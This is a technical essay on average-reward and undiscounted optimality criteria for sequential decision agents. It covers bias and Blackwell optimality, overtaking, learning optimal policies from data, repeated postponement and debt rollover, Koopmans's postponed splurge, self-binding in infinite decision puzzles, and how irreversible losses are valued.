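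The bias equation alone can also allow a policy that loses reward. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) gives an example in which an agent in state x can stay there for a reward of 0 per step or move to z, where it receives 0 forever. Suppose the move gives a reward of −1. Both options have gain 0. The values h(x) = −1 and h(z) = 0 solve the bias equation, and both actions reach the maximum under them, so an agent that checks only the gain and bias equations may move and lose 1 with no benefit. With these values, the correction equation would require y(x) ≥ 1 + y(x) for staying, which is impossible. The only solution that also satisfies the correction equation is h(x) = h(z) = 0, and under it the agent should stay.

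### Settling for a policy that nothing overtakes

Another response to the gaps, common in work on economic growth, is to weaken the definition of optimality so that a policy is optimal if no other policy is strictly better. As Jonsson notes, both of the robot's policies are then optimal for every c strictly between 0 and 2. The robot may take a job that pays 0.01 or refuse one that pays 1.99, so the definition gives it no guidance anywhere in the range where overtaking failed.

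*Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes on long but finite horizons* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2019) uses this weaker definition for agents that want to reach a target state. One strategy overtakes another if, from some date on, its probability of having reached the target is always higher. In one example, the agent chooses a success probability of 0, ½ or ⅞ for each attempt to reach the target. One strategy always chooses ½, and another repeats the cycle 0, ⅞, 0.

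| Attempts so far | Always ½ | Cycle 0, ⅞, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

The pattern repeats on a smaller scale in every later cycle, so neither strategy overtakes the other. But if the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step after it reaches the target, overtaking ranks the two, because the cumulative difference in expected reward converges to 3/7 in favor of always using ½. This equals the difference in expected arrival time, which is 2 attempts for always using ½ and 17/7 for the other strategy. In this case, overtaking failed to rank the strategies because of how the reward was specified, and a designer could fix this by specifying it differently.

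Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues also construct a process in which every strategy is overtaken by another, so even the weaker definition can leave no optimal strategy. Such a process requires special transition probabilities. They prove that if we draw the probabilities at random from a continuous distribution, some stationary strategy with no random choices overtakes every other stationary strategy.

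### What the axioms imply for policies

Blackwell's theorem shows that the limit-discounted criterion always has a best policy in a finite process, but leaves open whether a designer has to use that criterion. Jonsson addresses this question in three theorems about the streams that stationary policies produce when there are finitely many states and actions.

**Theorem 1.** Suppose a ranking satisfies Strong Pareto, Anonymity, Continuity, Stationarity and Additivity. If a stationary policy is optimal among stationary policies under this ranking, then it is also optimal among them under average overtaking, and is therefore bias-optimal.

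The theorem does not guarantee that the ranking has an optimal policy. For example, at c = 0.5, a ranking that satisfies the five axioms may select working or, like overtaking, select nothing, but it cannot select the job.

The proof relies on each stream being a repeating cycle plus a remainder with a finite sum. If two policies have equal gains and cycles of 2 and 3 steps, for example, both cycles repeat a whole number of times in 6 steps and earn the same total over that period. The cumulative difference s_T is then a pattern that repeats every 6 steps plus a part that converges. Such a sequence has a regular average, so Jonsson and Voorneveld's result on compensation for delay applies, and u can be at least as good as v only if the average of s_T is non-negative. If the gains differ, the five axioms imply that the policy with the higher gain is better.

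**Theorem 2** adds two axioms, and any ranking that satisfies all seven coincides with average overtaking on these streams. The first new axiom is completeness, which requires the ranking to compare any two streams in this class. At c = 0.5, the other axioms imply that the job is not at least as good as working, so by completeness working is strictly better. The second is a continuity axiom that settles ties. If u is at least as good as v whenever we add a positive amount, however small, to u's first reward, then u is at least as good as v without the addition. At c = 1, a small bonus for either option makes it better than the other, so without the bonus the two are equally good.

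Theorem 3, from the section on compensation, derives the same ranking from Strong Pareto, Additivity and the compensation principle. It obtains completeness as a consequence rather than assuming it. A designer may doubt that the average is the right compensation for delay. Theorem 2 still leads to that compensation if the designer accepts the five basic axioms and the continuity condition for ties, and wants an answer for every pair of stationary policies.

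Under either set of axioms, a best stationary policy exists and is bias-optimal. Yu and Heidt explain that, under the limit-discounted and average-overtaking criteria, a bias-optimal policy is also at least as good as any policy that depends on the date or on past events. But Jonsson proves that the axioms lead to these criteria only for stationary policies. A date-dependent policy may produce a stream with no long-run average, and so no amount that compensates for delaying it.

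The results also assume that the designer cares only about expected rewards. Pitera and Stettner study the objective (1/γ) ln E[e^(γS)], which adjusts the total reward S for risk, with a negative γ representing risk aversion. With discounting, the rewards still to come at step n have less weight, so the agent acts as if its risk parameter were γδⁿ. It becomes closer to risk-neutral over time, and its optimal policy usually changes with the date. Blackwell's theorem then holds only in a modified form. For each step n, if δ is close enough to 1, applying the discounted policy's step-n rule at every step is optimal for the risk-adjusted average. How close δ must be may depend on n.

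### Are finite processes enough in practice?

The 2017 forum post *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics* claims that finite decision processes cover all the streams we need in practice. A good argument for this is that a digital agent has finite memory and finitely many possible outputs, and a factory or a delivery schedule may be describable with finitely many states. If the rewards and transition probabilities are fixed, the theorems above apply.

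The post's author also worried that payoffs may change as we learn. Suppose a machine pays 1 with a fixed but unknown probability. The agent's best action depends on how many successes and failures it has seen, so the state has to include that count. After n attempts there are n + 1 possible counts, so the number of states grows without limit as the agent keeps learning. We could keep the number of states finite by recording only the first 1,000 attempts, which gives 501,501 possible counts, but the agent would then stop learning after attempt 1,000.

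In some problems, a best policy exists only if we make the process finite, and the cutoff we choose determines which policy is best. Suppose an agent can wait for a reward of 0 or stop waiting at step n and receive 1 − 1/n at that step and every later one. Stopping one step later always gives a higher long-run average, so no stopping step is best, and waiting forever earns nothing. With a discount factor of δ = 0.99, the best step to stop at is 10 (tied with 11), and with δ = 0.9999, it is 100 (tied with 101). The best step keeps moving later as δ approaches 1, so there is no Blackwell-optimal policy. If we make the process finite by assuming that waiting past a certain step brings no further improvement, the best policy is to stop at that step, whether we choose step 1,000 or step one million.

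Pitera and Stettner likewise note that the existence of Blackwell-optimal policies depends on the finite setting, and that counterexamples exist with countably infinite states unless further assumptions are added. The forum claim is therefore reasonable for repeating systems with fixed payoffs, but weak for an agent that is supposed to keep learning, because its designer has to choose where to cut the process off and the best policy may depend on that choice.

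### Learning the best policy from data

Even if the process is finite, an agent may not know its rewards and transition probabilities. Boone and Tuynman ask whether such an agent can find a bias-optimal or Blackwell-optimal policy by experimenting. They assume the process is communicating, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. The three-state example is not communicating because the robot never returns to Start, but a two-state version is. In that version, the job is on offer whenever the battery is full, and taking it leaves the battery full.

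At c = 1, working every other step gives (2, 0, 2, 0, …) and taking the job every time gives (1, 1, 1, …). Both have gain 1, but from a full battery working has bias ½ and the job has bias 0, so working is the only bias-optimal stationary policy. But if c is 1.000001, taking the job every time has the higher gain. The robot can never establish from data that c is exactly 1 rather than slightly more. A robot that chooses the best policy for its current estimate of c will switch whenever the estimate crosses 1, so it may never settle on the right policy.

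Boone and Tuynman solve this with an algorithm that treats near-ties as ties. After t steps, it estimates the process and allows a tolerance of t^(−1/4), which is 0.1 after 10,000 steps and 0.01 after 100 million. It keeps the actions that fall within the tolerance at one level of the optimality equations and compares them at the next level. The tolerance shrinks more slowly than the sampling error, so the algorithm eventually stops treating noise as a real difference. The tolerance also eventually becomes smaller than any real difference. For every level of optimality, including Blackwell's, the probability that the algorithm recommends a wrong policy tends to 0.

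It is harder to know when the recommendation is right. Boone and Tuynman prove that an algorithm can stop after a finite time and guarantee its recommendation at any chosen confidence level only if the process has exactly one Bellman-optimal policy. A policy is Bellman-optimal if its own gain and bias solve the gain and bias equations. The two-state robot at c = 1 has two such policies, although only one of them is bias-optimal. If a process has several, an arbitrarily small change to the rewards and transition probabilities can make one of them the only gain-optimal policy, and another small change can do the same for a different one. The algorithm cannot rule out either change from its data. The condition is the same whether the agent wants a gain-optimal, bias-optimal or Blackwell-optimal policy.

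When there is only one Bellman-optimal policy, Boone and Tuynman give a practical stopping rule. The algorithm calculates how far the true process could be from its estimate, and stops once every process within that distance has the same Bellman-optimal policy. For the remaining cases, they suggest looking for near-optimal policies. For the two-state robot, the wrong choice at c = 1.001 loses only about 0.001 per step, but the total loss grows without bound over an unlimited run.

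Yu and Heidt drop the assumption that the agent can always return. Their method covers processes in which the best gain depends on the starting state, including those with traps (states or groups of states that the agent cannot leave). The method requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

1. The method uses this map of transitions to divide the states into regions within which the agent can move freely, and temporary states that every policy eventually leaves for good.
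2. In each region, it learns the highest gain available if the agent stays there.
3. It then decides whether the agent should stay in each region or leave for another, treating the learned gain as the payoff for staying.
4. It combines these decisions into a policy for the whole process.

The estimated gains converge to the optimal ones, and after some finite time the policy is gain-optimal with probability 1. But it may lose a lot of reward before then. In one example, a region of three states has a best gain of ⅔, and the agent should leave it for a state with gain 1. It can reach the exit directly, losing K, or by a longer route, earning 2. Both routes give the same long-run average, but the direct one is worse by K + 2, and K can be arbitrarily large.

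To avoid such losses, Yu and Heidt extend the method to look for bias-optimal policies. The extended method subtracts the estimated optimal gain from every reward, then approximates the optimal bias by learning discounted values with a factor near 1. Subtracting the gain keeps these values small. For the stream (2, 0, 2, 0, …) at δ = 0.999, the discounted sum is about 1,000.5, but after we subtract 1 from each reward it is about 0.50025, close to the true bias of ½. The method then repeats the four steps with the negative of the learned bias as the reward, as in the correction equation. It eventually produces a bias-optimal policy if the tolerances are small enough and the discount factor is close enough to 1, but these thresholds depend on the process, which the agent does not fully know.

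In preliminary experiments, Yu and Heidt tested the methods on 100 randomly generated processes. The basic method found policies with gain within 0.01 of optimal from about 96% of states, but collected much less reward before settling into its long-run behavior. The bias-seeking version reached the optimal gain from slightly fewer states, but its early rewards were close to those of an exact bias-optimal policy. The experiments measured early reward rather than bias, and Yu and Heidt leave a comparison of bias to later work. Their method may also need data from several runs, because a single run in a process with traps may never visit some important states.

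## Can an agent exploit these criteria by imposing costs now and repaying later?

A criterion that treats all dates alike does not penalize delay itself. An agent might therefore cause a loss today, promise to make up for it later, and treat the promise as if it had already been kept. For example, an agent that runs an office building could cancel a cleaning shift this week and schedule an extra one in ten or even ten thousand years.

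We can compare each such plan with the status quo, the stream the agent would produce if it never imposed the cost. If u is the plan and v is the status quo, the cumulative difference s_T is a running balance, so the agent owes 1 when s_T = −1 and is 1 ahead when s_T = 1. When the balance is bounded and has a long-run average, the limit-discounted criterion ranks the plan by that average, which we call its score. A plan with a score of 0 is exactly as good as the status quo. Jonsson and Voorneveld do not apply their criterion to debts, so the scores below are new calculations from their definitions.

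### Four ways to borrow

| Plan minus status quo | Running balance | Score | Limit-discounted criterion | Catching-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 0, 0, +1, 0, 0, … | −1, −1, −1, 0, 0, … | 0 | equally good | equally good |
| −1, +1, −1, +1, … | −1, 0, −1, 0, … | −½ | worse | worse |
| −1, +2, −2, +2, … | −1, 1, −1, 1, … | 0 | equally good | unranked |
| −1, 0, 0, 0, … | −1, −1, −1, −1, … | −1 | worse | worse |

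The plan in the top row borrows 1 and repays it three steps later. Its score would still be 0 if repayment came after three million steps, because a finite stretch of debt has no effect on a long-run average. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would have to repay 2.73 after 100 steps, or about 23,000 after 1,000 steps, to break even. Under the limit-discounted criterion, repaying 1 is enough to offset a single loan of 1 after any finite delay.

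Anonymity requires this, and it is reasonable if the person who loses 1 is the one repaid later. If the steps stand for different people, the person who loses 1 may get nothing back, but the criterion still treats the plan as equal to the status quo.

In the second row, the agent borrows again as soon as it has repaid. A single repaid loan would not lower the score, but repeated loans leave the agent in debt half the time, and the score is −½. The agent in the third row also owes 1 at every odd step, but it repays more than it owes, so it is 1 ahead at every even step. Under the limit-discounted criterion, the credit offsets the debt. Catching-up cannot rank this plan against the status quo, because each is ahead by 1 infinitely often.

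### The charge is the average debt outstanding

If the balance never rises above 0, the score is minus the average debt outstanding. An agent that borrows 1 every ten steps and repays it nine steps later is in debt for nine steps out of ten, so its score is −0.9. If it borrows 100 each time, its score is −90.

The charge applies only once, even though the borrowing never ends. A single payment of 0.9, at any date, raises the balance by 0.9 from then on and makes the plan exactly as good as the status quo. A small amount of interest on every loan has a much larger effect. In the plan (−1, 1.01, −1, 1.01, …), the balance rises by 0.01 with each loan and never falls below 0 again after 100 loans. Interest of 1% per loan is therefore enough for both overtaking and the limit-discounted criterion to rank permanent borrowing above the status quo.

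An agent can also borrow infinitely often without lowering its score if the loans become rare enough. Suppose it borrows 1 at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and repays each loan one step later. The share of time in debt tends to 0, so the score is 0. This share still tends to 0 if the kth loan starts at step 4ᵏ and lasts 2ᵏ steps, even though each loan is twice as long as the one before. The tenth loan, for example, starts at step 1,048,576 and lasts 1,024 steps. Catching-up, as before, ranks both plans below the status quo because it counts shortfalls that keep recurring, however rare they are.

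Some patterns of debt have no definite equivalent in one-off compensation. Suppose the agent owes 1 at exactly the steps where Jonsson and Voorneveld's stream without an average is zero. Without compensation, the plan is worse than the status quo. One-off compensation of ¼ is enough to make it better, but for any amount strictly between 0 and ¼, the criterion does not rank the two.

### Rolling a debt over

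These scores apply only if the agent carries out its plan. An agent that chooses again at every step may never repay. Suppose it has borrowed 1. Every plan of the form "repay at step n" scores 0, so at any step, delaying repayment by one more step doesn't lower the score. But if the agent always delays, it never repays and its score is −1.

We can model this with two states, Pending and Settled. In Pending, the agent can wait, which earns 0 and leaves it in Pending, or repay, which earns 1 and leads to Settled, where it earns 0 forever. Always waiting and repaying both have a gain of 0, but in Pending, waiting has a bias of 0 and repaying has a bias of 1, so only repaying is bias-optimal.

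However, the bias equation does not reveal this. With the correct values h(Pending) = 1 and h(Settled) = 0, the two actions are worth the same:

- Waiting: 0 + h(Pending) = 1.
- Repaying: 1 + h(Settled) = 1.

In the next nested equation, waiting would require y(Pending) = −1 + y(Pending), which is impossible, so only repaying reaches the maximum.

The bias equation also has wrong solutions that lead the agent to wait. Suppose the agent believes that h(Pending) = 5. Waiting returns it to Pending, so waiting is worth 5, while repaying is worth 1. The agent therefore waits, the equation still holds, and nothing the agent observes while waiting contradicts the estimate. With a discount factor of 0.99, each update would multiply the estimate by 0.99, and after 161 updates it would fall below 1, the value of repaying.

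Blackwell optimality avoids the problem. For every discount factor δ below 1, repaying now is worth 1 and repaying one step later is worth δ, so the Blackwell-optimal policy repays at once. Using Blackwell optimality as a tie-break loses no value here, because all the repayment dates are otherwise equally good.

A small probability of repayment also works. If the agent repays with probability p > 0 at each step, it eventually repays with probability 1. The expected wait is 1/p steps, but the criteria don't penalize delay, so the score is 0 whether p is ½ or one in a million. If p = 0, the score is −1.

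AI safety researchers study a similar failure called the "procrastination paradox". An infinite sequence of agents shares a button, and each agent gets a reward of 1 if it or any later agent presses the button. Each agent leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it. If each agent also trusts the next one's proofs, it can conclude that somebody will press the button later, so nobody presses it. The belief that a later agent will press the button supports itself in the same way as the estimate of 5.

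Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about infinite series of theories of arithmetic in which each theory proves that whatever the next one proves is true. According to the theorem, these theories can describe only number systems that contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary whole number. Such a theory may prove that some agent n presses the button when n is one of the extra numbers, which no actual agent has.

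### When the repayment grows with the delay

The Blackwell tie-break works only if waiting brings no benefit. Suppose an agent causes a loss of ½ at the start and can compensate for it once, at a step k of its choice, with a reward of (k − 1)/k. Its total score is 0 if it compensates at step 2, 0.4 at step 10, and 0.49 at step 100. The score always rises with k, so no step is best. Never compensating scores −½, which is worse than compensating at any step from 2 on.

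The reward of (k − 1)/k for collecting at step k comes from *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, a theoretical paper on how to value an agent's future. An agent that lives for m steps does best by collecting at step m, its last. As m grows, the best step for collecting moves later without limit, and an agent that follows the limiting policy waits forever and gets 0.

A moving horizon does not stop the agent from postponing its reward forever. If the agent always looks ten steps ahead, it plans at each step to collect the reward at the end of its current window. One step later the window has moved, and the agent postpones again. According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the source of the earlier example of working for ever-longer holidays, an agent that starts without knowing the rule would discover it by trial and then also put off its holiday indefinitely.

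Philosophers have discussed the same structure using a charity instead of an agent. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a 1995 paper by C. Landesman on when to terminate a charitable trust. In that case, postponing the gains makes greater gains possible, so no choice has the highest value.

As in the previous section's example of an agent that can always gain by waiting longer, a best policy exists if the repayment eventually stops growing. That policy is to repay when the growth stops, so whoever bears the cost has to wait until then.

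### Postponing the same cycle forever

Under the compensation principle, a reward of ½ compensates for delaying u = (1, 0, 1, 0, …) by one step, so (½, u) is exactly as good as u. By Stationarity, (½, ½, u) is also exactly as good as u, and so is u preceded by a million rewards of ½. If the agent accepts the same delay at every step, it never starts u and receives (½, ½, ½, …).

This stream is worse than u, even though each postponement in the endless series was fair. Its balance relative to u is −½, 0, −½, 0, …, which averages −¼.

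Whether the agent gains or loses depends on where the cycle starts. For (0, 1, 0, 1, …), the same series of postponements gains ¼. In general, the agent exchanges a stream for a constant one that gives the original's long-run average at every step. The constant stream has a bias of 0, so the agent loses the original stream's bias, or gains if that bias is negative. The robot with a full battery has a bias of ½, so it loses ½ if it permanently leaves its usual work for an odd job that gives a reward of 1 at every step.

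An agent can lose even if every offer is strictly better than fair, so the loss doesn't depend on ties, where a fair offer gives the agent no reason to accept. Suppose the payments are 0.55, 0.525, 0.5125 and so on, with the bonus above ½ halving each time. Each further postponement is then strictly better than starting u at that point. The bonuses add up to 0.1, so an agent that accepts every offer still loses 0.15.

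However, someone who controls the offers can take at most ¼ from this agent, no matter how long the series lasts. A fixed bonus, such as 0.01 each time, would give the agent 0.51 at every step, leaving it better off than with u.

### A finite cost for a permanent gain

The machine upgrade in the section on overtaking reduced reward by 5 and then added 0.1 to every later reward. Likewise, any finite loss K at the first step is acceptable if it adds a fixed ε > 0 to every later reward, however small. The balance reaches 0 at T = 1 + K/ε and then grows without limit. With K = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01, the plan breaks even only after 100 million steps of gains, but this delay makes no difference under overtaking, catching-up or the limit-discounted criterion.

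With a fixed discount factor, the plan's value is −K + εδ/(1 − δ), which is at least 0 only if

δ ≥ K/(K + ε).

For K = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01, δ has to be within about 0.00000001 of 1. At the threshold, the time scale 1/(1 − δ) equals 1 + K/ε, the same step at which the undiscounted balance reaches 0. A discount factor therefore limits how long an agent will wait for later rewards to offset an early loss, and without discounting there is no such limit.

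The conclusion also depends on the gain being permanent. If the improvement has a probability q of failing for good at each step, its expected total is at most ε/q. The plan above is then worthwhile only if q is at most about one in 100 million. An agent that treats a very durable improvement as permanent can mistakenly accept enormous losses. The same arithmetic applies with the signs reversed, so no finite gain can outweigh a permanent loss.

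A series of such plans can leave the agent much worse off. Suppose that at every step n the agent can give up 2 units of reward for an upgrade that adds 1/2ⁿ to every later reward. Each upgrade eventually makes up for the loss, though the twentieth takes about two million steps. By Additivity, taking any one upgrade is better than declining it, whichever others the agent takes. The combined gains never exceed 1 per step, so the rewards stay bounded.

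| Upgrades the agent buys | Rewards while buying | Reward afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0 |
| the first 5 | −2, −1.5, −1.25, −1.125, −1.0625 | 0.969 |
| the first 10 | −2, −1.5, −1.25, … | 0.999 |
| all | −2, −1.5, −1.25, …, rising towards −1 | – |

Buying ten upgrades is better than buying five, and buying eleven is better still. An agent that buys every one never stops incurring costs, and its rewards settle near −1, which is far worse than buying nothing. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 buys the first five and stops, and one with 0.999 stops after eight. Both do better in the long run than an undiscounted agent that judges each upgrade separately.

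The limit-discounted criterion compares whole streams, and it ranks the plan of buying every upgrade below all the others in the table. But no plan is best under this criterion, so an agent that keeps looking for an improvement on its current plan will keep finding one.

### Koopmans's postponed splurge

Tjalling Koopmans found a similar problem in 1965 while studying how much a growing society should save. Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, explains how it arises. Output at each date goes to consumption or to new capital, the population grows at a constant rate, and the planner adds up everyone's utility without discounting. Saving raises future output and lets people splurge later by consuming the capital they have built up. The splurge produces more total utility when more people share in it. With population growth of 2% a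 year, waiting 35 years doubles the total utility of a splurge that gives each person the same benefit.

The planner therefore always gains by postponing consumption, provided that investment is high enough to keep capital per person from falling. In the limit, society saves everything and consumes nothing, which Koopmans called "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". Shiell gives a proof using finite horizons. If the world ends at a known date T, the best plan builds up capital and then consumes all of it by T. A later T lowers initial consumption and raises peak capital. As T goes to infinity, these plans approach one in which consumption is always 0.

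The paradox depends on giving each person equal weight. Koopmans showed that a best plan exists if the planner gives equal weight to each date instead. That plan leads to the "golden rule", the highest level of consumption per person that society can maintain indefinitely. Weighting people equally makes the weight on each date grow with the population, which has the same effect as a negative discount rate on the utility of the average person. *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, published by the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, includes a discussion of Koopmans's paper in which a participant summarized his finding that with an infinite future and a negative rate, there is no utility function to maximize.

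Total utility in Koopmans's model grows without limit, so the limit-discounted criterion, which covers only bounded streams, does not apply. The upgrades show that the difficulty remains even when rewards are bounded.

Shiell proposes to allow only plans in which consumption never falls. This excludes the splurge, because consumption has to drop once the capital is gone, and a best plan then exists that rises to the golden rule and stays there. He also builds the idea into the objective by penalizing any departure from golden-rule utility, above as well as below. This objective violates Strong Pareto, because higher utility is no longer always better. Allowing only non-falling plans would not help with the upgrades, since the rewards of an agent that buys all of them never fall. The restriction works in Koopmans's model because society can reach the golden rule, whereas the upgrades have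 no highest attainable level.

Economists have used the paradox to argue for discounting. Rendall (2018) rejects this argument in *Discounting and the Paradox of the Indefinitely Postponed Splurge*, claiming that endless saving could not trap a society in which every generation followed, or even tried to follow, undiscounted utilitarianism. In *Discounting and the Argument from Demandingness*, he reasons that a moral rule has to apply to everyone in a relevantly similar position, so if we ought to invest nearly all our income, every later generation ought to do the same. That would keep everyone poor forever, which he thinks no plausible theory could require.

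This reply is convincing against endless saving. It amounts to judging the whole policy "always save" by the stream it produces, as the limit-discounted criterion does when it ranks never repaying below repaying. But the reply does not show when a society should stop saving. In the upgrade example, buying ten upgrades and buying eleven both avoid the trap, and buying eleven is always better.

Rendall thinks the real difficulty is that we cannot use undiscounted utilitarianism to decide how much to save unless we can foresee the end of the world. In the simplest case, knowing the probability of the world ending at each step would be enough, because it works like a discount factor. With a 1% chance at each step the agent buys five upgrades, and with 0.1% it buys eight. An agent with no idea of the probability cannot calculate a number this way. Rendall considers discounting a defensible response,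 but only when combined with a rule against risking catastrophe.

He also doubts the economic premise. He asks whether we would be much better off today if the ancient Greeks or Romans had invested more, and suspects that material investment rarely pays off over such long periods. If he is right, a one-off cost rarely produces permanent gains. He accepts, however, that we can benefit distant generations by leaving them culture and an unspoiled planet.

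### Can an agent commit itself to stopping?

The debts, postponements and upgrades all lead to trouble through a series of choices that each look acceptable. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) study such puzzles in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. In "Trumped", a man in Purgatory can spend one day in Hell in exchange for two days in Heaven later. Each evening he gets the same offer, with the two days added to those he has already earned. If a day in Hell is worth −1, a day in Heaven 1 and a day in Purgatory 0, accepting n offers and then stopping gives a total of n. But he accepts every offer, so he spends eternity in Hell, with a reward of −1 at every step.

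Arntzenius and colleagues argue that the agent's mistake is to ignore which later offers he will accept. An offer that is good by itself can be worthless in combination with the others. Similarly, an agent with a pending debt can assume that waiting causes no loss only if it will actually repay later.

But taking future choices into account is not always enough. In the puzzle "Satan's Apple", Eve can take any of infinitely many pieces of an apple. She wants as much apple as possible, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she has to leave the Garden, and staying matters more to her than any amount of apple. She is better off taking any given piece, whatever she does about the others. The upgrades have the same structure.

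Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if Eve decides about all the pieces at once, she should not take every piece, even though taking each one is better than leaving it. In an infinite problem, she can be rational without choosing the better option for every piece. She still has no best choice, because whatever finite number she takes, taking one more would be better. They suggest ranking the choices and, if there is a ceiling on what she can gain, picking one close to it. For the upgrades, where the ceiling is 1 per step, buying ten gives 0.999.

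If Eve decides about one piece at a time and can bind herself to a plan, she commits to taking a million pieces and stops. If she can't bind herself, and believes that her present choice has no effect on later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues hold that she is rationally required to take each piece, and so loses the Garden. They compare her to an infinite group of advisors in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Advisor 37 cannot influence the others, so advising Eve to take piece 37 can only make her better off. In their view, this shows that Eve lacks a useful ability, that of binding herself, and not that she is irrational.

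Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, disagrees. He argues that their defense has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and that we should not excuse a decision rule just because it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves. His objection is especially strong for an artificial agent, since its designer chooses the decision rule and can often build in a commitment. A designer who installs step-by-step reasoning without such a commitment is responsible for the result, whether or not we call the agent rational.

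*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes the general pattern as a sequence of choices whose limit is worth much less than the value the choices approach. For the rolled-over debt, repaying on any date scores 0, and never repaying, which is the limit, scores −1. The paper compares this to having intransitive preferences and notes that such agents are vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that ends in a sure loss, although their preferences have no obvious defect.

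The commitment also has to be reliable. Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with pointing out that if Eve has a one in ten million chance of taking each later piece, independently of the others, she will almost certainly take infinitely many. An agent that has decided to stop buying upgrades faces the same danger, because it will keep lapsing occasionally forever and loses 2 each time, while the gains become negligible. Small random lapses help an agent with a pending debt, because a single one is enough to repay it.

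In the debt example, the agent may not need a separate commitment device. If it computes the Blackwell-optimal policy, it repays at the first opportunity and has no later decision at which to change its mind. In the upgrade example, no Blackwell-optimal policy exists, so the designer has to choose a stopping point, even though stopping slightly later would always be better.

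## What changes when a cost cannot be reversed?

The agent in the previous section could make up for every loss it took on, but a delivery robot that breaks a customer's vase can never undo the damage. People call many such costs irreversible, but the criteria treat them very differently depending on whether the robot loses reward once, loses reward at every later step, or loses an option it might have wanted.

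A one-off loss lowers the running balance by a fixed amount. If breaking the vase reduces reward by 50 once, the balance against the status quo stays at −50 unless later rewards change it. Even though the vase stays broken, an extra reward of 50 at any later date brings the balance back to 0.

Suppose the robot permanently damages its motor and receives 1 less reward per step from then on. Its long-run average reward falls by 1. A one-time compensation of R leaves a balance of R − T after T steps, which is negative once T exceeds R, so no finite compensation can offset the loss forever.

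Losing an option doesn't necessarily lower any reward. Yu and Heidt mention an agent that goes down a steep slope and cannot climb back. The agent has lost nothing if everything it will ever need is at the bottom, but if the only charging station is at the top, the loss may be permanent.

| Cost | Change in long-run average | Finite repayment that outweighs it |
|---|---|---|
| One-off loss of 50 | none | anything above 50 |
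| Permanent loss of 1 per step | falls by 1 | none |
| Lost option | depends on what the agent would have chosen | depends on what the agent would have chosen |

Switching to another undiscounted criterion does not change the result for permanent losses. After enough steps, the status quo has the larger total and the larger reward at every later step, so even the Basu–Mitra criterion ranks it higher, as does every ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto, Anonymity and Additivity. Some philosophers reach a similar conclusion without putting the entries in order. Jonsson cites a principle of Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan under which one future is better than another if, with finitely many exceptions, its entries all lie above some level and the other's all lie below a lower level. This principle ranks conservation, (2, 2, 2, …), above depletion, (3, 3, 1, 1, …).

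### A small chance of a permanent loss

Suppose an agent can collect a one-off gain of 1,000 at the first step, but doing so carries a 0.001 chance of landing in a trap that costs 1 at every later step. The expected cumulative difference between accepting and refusing is

s_T = 1000 − 0.001(T − 1).

The cumulative advantage of accepting over refusing falls to 0 after a million steps in which the trap may have been reducing reward, and is negative from then on. Overtaking, catching-up and the limit-discounted criterion therefore all rank refusing higher. With a discount factor of δ, accepting is worth 1000 − 0.001δ/(1 − δ) relative to refusing, so a discounter refuses only if δ exceeds 1,000,000/1,000,001, or about 0.999999.

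A smaller chance of a permanent loss delays the point at which the expected total turns negative, but it doesn't change the overtaking ranking. If an action gains G once and has probability p of causing a loss of c at every later step, the expected total turns negative after about G/(pc) steps. Someone who discounts future rewards refuses the action only if their discount factor δ is above G/(G + pc).

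| Chance of the trap | Steps until the gain of 1,000 is used up | A discounter refuses only if 1 − δ is below about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 billion | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 1 in 1,000 trillion |

In expectation, any positive chance of a permanent loss therefore outweighs every finite gain, but no single run matches the expectation. In 999 runs out of 1,000, the agent that accepts is ahead by 1,000 forever, while in the remaining run it falls behind without limit.

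Gambles repeated at constant risk are easier to judge because the bad outcome eventually becomes almost certain. Suppose the agent can gain 1 at every step, each time with a 0.001 chance of the same trap. If it always accepts, it is still free after 1,000 steps with probability 0.37 and after 5,000 steps with probability 0.007. Its long-run average is −1, compared with 0 for refusing, yet an agent that discounts with δ = 0.99 values always accepting at about 82. If the chance of the trap instead halves with each offer, the total chance of being trapped stays below 0.002, the long-run average of accepting is at least 0.996, and the agent should accept every time.

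### Is this prudence or paralysis?

If one action carries no risk of a trap, the agent takes it, no matter how large a finite gain the other actions offer. If a designer models "switch off" as perfectly safe and every other action as slightly risky, the agent will switch itself off unless another action also offers a permanent gain.

Doing nothing is rarely safe, though. A maintenance robot that stays in its dock may miss a leak that ruins the building. When every action carries some risk, the agent compares the expected permanent losses and uses finite gains only to break ties. So it would turn down a guaranteed reward of one million to lower its chance of the trap from 0.0010001 to 0.001.

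The agent is also not cautious in the ordinary sense, because it gives a small chance of a permanent gain as much weight as a small chance of a permanent loss. Suppose an action has a 0.001 chance of lowering reward by 1 per step forever and a 0.0011 chance of raising it by 1 per step forever. Its expected average reward is 0.0001 higher than the status quo, so the agent accepts, and it would give up any finite amount of total reward to do so.

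These decisions also depend on probabilities that nobody can measure. If an action has caused no harm in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its chance of causing harm is about 3/n. A thousand safe trials are therefore compatible with a chance of 0.003, which is three times the chance in the example. No number of safe trials can establish that the chance is 0.

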